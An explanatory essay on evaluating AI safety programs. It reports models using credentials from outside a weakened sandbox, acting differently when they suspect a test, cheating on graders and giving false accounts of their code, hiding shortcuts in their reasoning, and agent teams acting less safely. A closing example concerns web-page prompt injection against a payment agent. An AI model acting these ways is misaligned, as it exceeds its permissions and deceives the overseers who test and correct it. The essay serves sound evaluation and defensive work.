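Reading the reasoning may be less reliable for some models than for others. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

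### A lower rate of misconduct, and more suspicion of tests

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to use credentials or files from outside its sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain a model's actions. Anthropic's testers had deliberately weakened the sandbox. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

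Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic said this made the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. AISI tested a pre-release version and found that in 96% of cases it considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. According to cheema, test awareness appeared to affect a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's own audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

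The 3.1% could therefore reflect very different rates of misconduct when Mythos 5.2 did not suspect a test. Suppose it never reached outside the sandbox when it did suspect one. If it suspected a test in 43% of scenarios, it must have reached outside in about 5% of the others, but if it suspected one in 96%, that rate rises to about 78%. These figures are only illustrative, because the 43% and 96% come from other tests and the model may sometimes misbehave even when it suspects a test.

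A less extreme calculation suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. In peralice's experiment, telling Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark cut its rate of shortcuts about fivefold. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If suspicion of being tested had reduced Mythos 5.2's sandbox rate by the same factor, the rate without it would be about 15%, well below the 39% for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 also did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, although the audits found less test awareness in it.

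On a larger set of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice tentatively concluded that it lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 may have scored better mainly because it recognizes artificial temptations. At first, peralice suspected that the graders were wrong to accuse it, because its descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but the code showed that some of those descriptions were false.

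A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two studies. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being tested. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found no reliable improvement in Gemini, which took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. A model that recognizes a test may therefore look safer or more dangerous than it is.

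In the simulated replications of Mythos 5's attack on real people, the model often wrongly concluded that its targets were not real. A model that is quick to suspect a test may make the same mistake while working for a customer.

Developers could learn more by randomly varying how realistic a scenario looks and reporting the rate of misconduct at each level. They could then compare the most realistic versions with records of ordinary use. Even if a model suspects a test every time, the results are informative as long as it acts as it would in real use.

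### Comparing remedies for unsafe AI teams

A developer that finds unsafe behavior still has to choose a remedy, and the obvious ones may not work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) studied why several AI agents working together can act less safely than one agent using the same model, then measured the results of organizing the team in various ways.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average would be $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals,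 so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

The ordinary team had eight programmers and a manager that divided up the work. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

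Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. An agent assigned one part of the program might never test the whole, or might notice that the program missed sick patients but treat this as another agent's problem. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the sepsis task, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that effect disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

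| Compared with the ordinary team | Increase in share of sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, discovery and attempted repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The gain from group chat could be due to chance. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Each of these changes would look like a sensible precaution in a company's report.

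Appointing a safety lead worked better. The manager made one of the programmers responsible for the safety of the whole program, and that programmer could change any file. With the lead alone, two of the five models still had uneven results. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the news recommender, this combination brought four of the models to within a few points of a single agent's score, but Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind.

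The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made agents more cautious in writing their own parts. More caution is not always better, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis but cost $4,000 per patient. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard, but a hospital might prefer a different balance between missed cases and cost.

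The evidence for the remedies is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. The researchers controlled how each team was organized and ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times, but did not control which teams tested their programs or tried to fix them. They used an AI model to identify these behaviors in the transcripts and instructed it to support each finding with a quotation, but they also told it beforehand how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgments. On the news recommender, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

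Srinivasan and colleagues also asked agents to write consulting proposals for ten imaginary clients, some of whom wanted unethical help, such as getting around sanctions. An AI judge rated proposals from teams of Opus 4.1 agents as less ethical than those from a single Opus 4.1 agent. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ratings above the single agent's, and adding a safety document as well worked best. For most of the newer models, the difference between teams and single agents was smaller on this task. All the agents in the study were Claude models, and teams built from other companies' models may need different remedies.

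## How to judge a safety program by its effects

Srinivasan and colleagues could compare remedies for unsafe AI teams because they ran each version about 30 times on a task they knew how to score. A company or government usually runs a safety program once, while its AI systems and their users keep changing. It can still learn whether the program works, but only if it plans the comparison before the program begins.

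### A procedure

Evaluators should take these steps in order:

1. Name the harm. It should be something an outsider could count, such as money that criminals steal through a company's AI agents, rather than "misuse".
2. State how the program should reduce the harm, link by link, from the money spent to the incidents prevented.
3. Choose a comparison that can show what would have happened without the program.
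4. Write down which results would lead to ending, changing or expanding the program.
5. Measure the harm, the side effects and the links in between.
6. Publish the results, including disappointing ones, and list anything withheld.

Managers should choose which result will be decisive before they see any data, because otherwise they can search for a flattering one. A useless program has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to improve any one measure by more than the usual statistical threshold. If its managers check ten independent measures afterward, the chance that at least one looks like a success is about 22%. Managers should also decide which result would justify spending more, because a company that plans only for failure may neglect a program that works.

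Asking the staff whether a program helped is a poor substitute for measuring its effects. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced programmers work on a total of 246 tasks and randomly decided for each task whether AI tools were allowed. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterward believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Publication lets outsiders check whether an evaluation changed anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an outside review connected with the release of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. OpenAI had tried to find out how dangerous the models could become if a criminal retrained them, and it asked outside experts to review its method. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

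### Ways to make the comparison

In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported a trial in which clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but the researchers did not detect a difference in how patients fared. The trial is therefore good evidence that the tool prevents errors, but weak evidence that it improves health.

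Randomization works less well when protecting one group affects the other. If criminals notice that half of a company's accounts have a new filter, they may concentrate on the other half, which makes the filter look better than it is. Putting a sham filter on the other half can help hide which accounts have the real one.

A company that intends to protect everyone can introduce a safeguard in stages and choose the order at random. Those still waiting then serve as the comparison group. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used a gradual introduction, though not a random one, to study an AI assistant for 5,172 customer-support workers. They reported in 2025 that it raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by an estimated 15%. A company could evaluate a new incident-reporting system in the same way. The comparison accounts for events that affect both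 groups at once, such as the release of a new model. It is less useful for effects that take years to appear, because no comparison group remains once everyone has the safeguard.

Covert testing measures how often a safeguard catches problems planted by testers. In March 2025, Anthropic reported an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the exercise suggests that an audit with limited access can miss a serious flaw. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI and METR have also stress-tested a system for catching misbehaving models. Tests like these do not show how common the planted problem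 is in real use.

Researchers test whether AI helps novices do something dangerous by randomly giving some of them an AI model and comparing the groups on safer tasks that require similar skills. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran such a trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. But the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so the trial does not rule out a substantial danger.

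That May, Anthropic had reported a larger effect in a trial that asked people to write plans for obtaining biological weapons. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. Writing a plan is only an early step toward carrying it out, which may partly explain why the effect was larger. To evaluate a safeguard, researchers could add a group that used the same model with the safeguard switched on. They would have to repeat such trials as models improved.

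Counting incidents before and after a program is cheaper and measures real harm, so it suits common problems such as fraud. But chance, regression to the mean and growth in AI use can all make the count misleading. Dividing incidents by use corrects only for growth in use. If incidents fall from 20 to 10 while use doubles, the rate per use has fallen by 75%.

When nobody can run a trial or wait for incidents, analysts can build a risk model that links the safeguard to expected harm, as break-even analysis does for airport security. In a model with 200 attempted attacks a year, if 10% of attackers get past a filter, 2% of those can carry out the attack, and each attack does $50 million of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. A filter that let only 5% through would prevent $10 million of that harm. But if the 2% could be anything from 0.2% to 20%, the benefit could be anything from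 $1 million to $100 million. Gan's model of slower AI development has a similar weakness. A risk model is most useful for showing which unknown quantity matters most, so that researchers can study it next.

### Two calculations for small numbers

Say a country records 20 serious AI incidents in the year before a new rule and 10 in the year after. If incidents occur independently, the difference between two such counts typically varies by about the square root of their sum. Dividing the difference by this amount gives a z-score:

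z = (20 − 10) / √(20 + 10) ≈ 1.8

Researchers usually want a z-score of at least 1.96 before they reject chance as an explanation. If the danger had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, or about 10% by a more exact method, so chance remains a plausible explanation. The counts are compatible with anything from a 77% fall in the underlying rate to a 7% rise.

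It would be just as wrong to conclude that the rule had failed. Even if it had halved the expected number of incidents from 20 to 10, the z-score from comparing one year with the other would reach 1.96 a little less than half the time. With two years on each side and counts of 40 and 20, the z-score would be 2.6. The evidence is weaker if incidents come in clusters. If every attacker caused two incidents, the one-year comparison would be between ten attackers and five, with a z-score of only 1.3.

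The other calculation estimates how high the failure rate could be when tests find no failures. If a safeguard fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. A company would need about three million trials without a failure to support the claim that its safeguard fails less than once in a million uses. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

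The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. A thousand prompts may consist of 50 situations, each worded in 20 ways. If the wording makes little difference, the bound is close to 3/50, or 6%, rather than 0.3%.

### Proxies for catastrophes, and how they decay

Evaluators can't wait for enough AI catastrophes to compare companies that have a safety program with companies that don't, so they need proxies. Some proxies are closer to the harm than others. For example, whether hired intruders can steal a model is a better proxy for security than how many employees have taken a security course.

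A proxy tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for improving it, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a company might pay its safety team a bonus for blocking more of a fixed list of 200 attacks. Over a year, the filter's score on that list could rise from 80% to 98%, while the share of new attacks it blocks rises only from 78% to 79%.

Some decay in scores happens without gaming, through regression to the mean. A company that chooses the filter with the highest score should expect that filter's lead to shrink on a fresh test.

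AI training can speed up this decay, because it adjusts a model toward whatever earns a reward. When Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts less but did not take fewer. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for high-scoring answers. As this training continued, models could increasingly favor what the grader wanted over what the user had asked for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the tests of good behavior.

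Evaluators can slow the decay by keeping some tests secret, replacing them often and never using them in training. They can also track the gap between the rewarded score and a measure that nobody is rewarded for improving. When the gap widens, as it did in the example of the 200 attacks, they need another proxy.

### When better reporting looks like more danger

Another weakness of incident counts is that people don't report every incident. If 100 incidents occur in a year and people report 20% of them, the official count is 20. Suppose a new program prevents 40 incidents a year and also makes reporting easier, so that people report 70% of the remaining 60. The count will rise to 42 even though the system has become safer. An official who judged the program by the count might cancel it, and a company that expected this might discourage reports.

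Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, up from 149 in 2023. The z-score for this increase is about 4.3, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But wider use of AI or more press attention could, even if each system had become safer.

Comparing two independent sources can help estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose customers report 30 incidents, automatic monitoring finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists. Customers reported 12 of the 40 incidents that monitoring found, or 30%. If their 30 reports are also 30% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total, and about 42 are on neither list. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. If both sources tend to notice the same obvious incidents, the estimate will be too low.

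### Who should measure

A company knows its own systems best, but it also has the most to gain from a favorable result. Outside evaluators are therefore more credible, though they need access to those systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late, because behavior like the break-in at Hugging Face can arise much earlier in development. It proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Apollo Research does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

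Anthropic started giving METR staff such access in 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as embedded assessors. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce is a nonprofit that will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. The four assessors work under different terms. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on Apollo Research's statements about its pilot, which Mowshowitz quotes.

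| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff | Apollo: six staff for four months. Transluce: a team for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to each assessor's agreed task. OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories and decides what falls into each | OpenAI can request them for confidential or non-public information |
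| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
| Can evaluators explain how redactions affected their conclusions? | Yes | Yes, for Apollo and Transluce |

Anthropic's terms give evaluators broader access than OpenAI's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen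 the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. OpenAI's terms are still an improvement for outsiders, because its 2025 contracts with outside testers required its written approval before they published anything.

METR's first results show how much redaction can matter even without a veto. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the missing material, which it considered commercially sensitive and useful to other AI developers. In the company's reply, White (2026) accepted that this made METR's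 work hard for others to verify.

A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public. OpenAI has a partial version of this. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee belongs to the organization under review.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. But its findings are some evidence that it can still disagree with Anthropic in public. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but it thought they might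 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Gyges is right, however, that METR cannot make Anthropic act on such a finding. Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, but bank examiners can call on a regulator's powers.

More access would not solve every problem. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone can yet "verify" or "audit" a company's safety in the usual sense. Cotra's reasons are that companies rarely make claims specific enough to check and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An embedded evaluator can help by insisting that the company state in advance which harm it means and what result would be decisive. To learn whether the evaluators reduce risk, a company could plant flaws for them to find and record which decisions changed because of their work.

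### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a measure called perplexity to limit how capable AI models become. Before a language model learns to hold a conversation, its developer trains it to predict text. For each fragment of text, the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the fragment that really came next, then over N fragments:

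Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity and loss mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. If that probability were one in two, the perplexity would be 2 and the loss about 0.69.

Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76.

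Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he raised three objections to using loss as a limit: it doesn't capture what a model learns afterward through reinforcement learning, companies can change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model, and a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the scores.

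The figures below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), support his first objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

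Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters over time, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the usual progress would continue under a limit (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' models, which is uncertain. Slowing progress by half might still be worthwhile. But no company in the data was working under a limit. If a limit led companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, progress could slow by less than half.

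Companies could also game the measure. Ivanov points out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. Regulators would notice that trick, but subtler ones could raise a model's loss without making the model less capable. This is Goodhart's law again, since companies have so far had reason only to lower their models' loss, and a limit would give them a reason to raise it.

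Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes perplexity as highly useful despite missing at least half the picture. It quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power alone because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how far AI speeds up AI research, but these have problems too. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when it included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method,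 so people could easily disagree about whether a company had crossed a limit based on that index.

Kaplan's evidence is strong enough to reject loss as the only limit, but weaker against using it as one of several. Companies could test the idea by adopting a limit for six months while letting embedded evaluators track capability. If Ivanov's estimate holds for their models, scores should rise by about 3.5 points. A much larger rise would suggest that the companies were making up for the limit in other ways.

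### What evaluation costs

METR's first assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and Anthropic employees sat for about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, so donors cover most of the cost. Outside evaluators can also create security risks. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems for internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target.

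A trial can also delay protection. Suppose a filter would prevent eight thefts a month if every customer had it. A six-month trial that withholds it from half of them allows 24 thefts that the company could have prevented. Accepting that risk may be reasonable to avoid years of spending on a filter that does nothing, but it would be indefensible if earlier tests had already shown that the filter worked. If the company cannot install the filter everywhere at once, a staggered rollout provides a comparison without adding to the delay.

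Funders who insist on measured results may also favor whatever is easy to measure. For example, two programs might cost the same. A trial shows that the first prevents $5 million of fraud a year. The second protects powerful models from theft, and experts' estimates of its value range from $1 million to $100 million a year. A funder who accepts only evidence from trials will choose the first, although the second could easily be worth more. Funders may be similarly drawn to Project Glasswing's record of software repairs, because repairs are much easier to count than the attacks they prevent. Funders can reserve part of their budget for programs that no trial can evaluate, and check the links they can observe between those programs and lower risk, for instance by hiring intruders to try to steal a model.

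Some programs are too small to be worth evaluating. A $200,000 trial of a $50,000 training course makes sense only if many other organizations are likely to copy the course.

### A program from start to finish

Consider a company whose AI agent shops and pays bills for its customers. Criminals hide instructions in web pages to trick the agent into sending them money. The company is thinking of adding a monitor, a second AI model that checks each payment and asks the customer to confirm any that look suspicious.

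The company defines the harm as unauthorized payments from customers' accounts, made by any method and counted by the customers' banks. If it counted only payments made by the agent, it would miss thefts by criminals who switched to other methods. Such thefts affect about one account in 1,000 each quarter, with an average loss of $2,000. The monitor can reduce this harm only if it detects a suspicious payment and the customer refuses it.

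For the comparison, the company randomly gives the monitor to 200,000 of its 400,000 accounts for one quarter. Without the monitor, it would expect about 200 thefts in each group. The monitor costs $60,000 for the quarter, and the company estimates that false alarms will take up another $30,000 worth of customers' time. The monitor therefore has to prevent 45 thefts to be worth using.

Before the trial, the company writes down four rules. If the monitor prevents more than 45 thefts and chance is an unlikely explanation, the company will give it to every customer. If it prevents more than 45 but the result could easily be due to chance, the company will extend the trial by a quarter. If it prevents fewer than 45 but catches most planted attacks, the company will redesign it. If it prevents fewer than 45 and catches few planted attacks, the company will drop it. An outside evaluator keeps a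 copy of the rules.

At the end of the quarter, banks have counted 200 thefts in the group without the monitor and 130 in the group with it, a 35% reduction (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%). The z-score is 3.9, so chance is a poor explanation. A company with a tenth as many customers might have seen 20 thefts and 13, for a z-score of 1.2, and would have had to continue the trial.

Testers also planted 500 harmless attacks, and the monitor caught 450 of them, or 90%. The banks' records show why thefts fell by so much less. In the group without the monitor, only 100 of the 200 thefts involved the agent. The group with the monitor also had 100 thefts by other methods, plus 30 that involved the agent. The monitor missed ten of those 30. It flagged the other 20, but the customers approved the payments anyway.

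The monitor prevented about 70 thefts totaling $140,000, at a cost of $90,000, so the company follows its rule and extends the monitor to everyone. At the low end of the confidence interval, the monitor would have prevented only 38 thefts and cost more than it saved. The company therefore adds the remaining accounts in stages, in random order, to get a better estimate. It also starts a second trial to see whether a clearer warning would stop customers from approving fraudulent payments.

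The company publishes the rules it set beforehand, the number of thefts in each group and the costs. It withholds details of the 50 planted attacks that got through until it has fixed the weaknesses. The outside evaluator confirms that the missing details do not affect the conclusion. The company publishes both the 90% detection rate and the 35% fall in thefts, because readers who saw only the detection rate would greatly overestimate how much protection the monitor provides.
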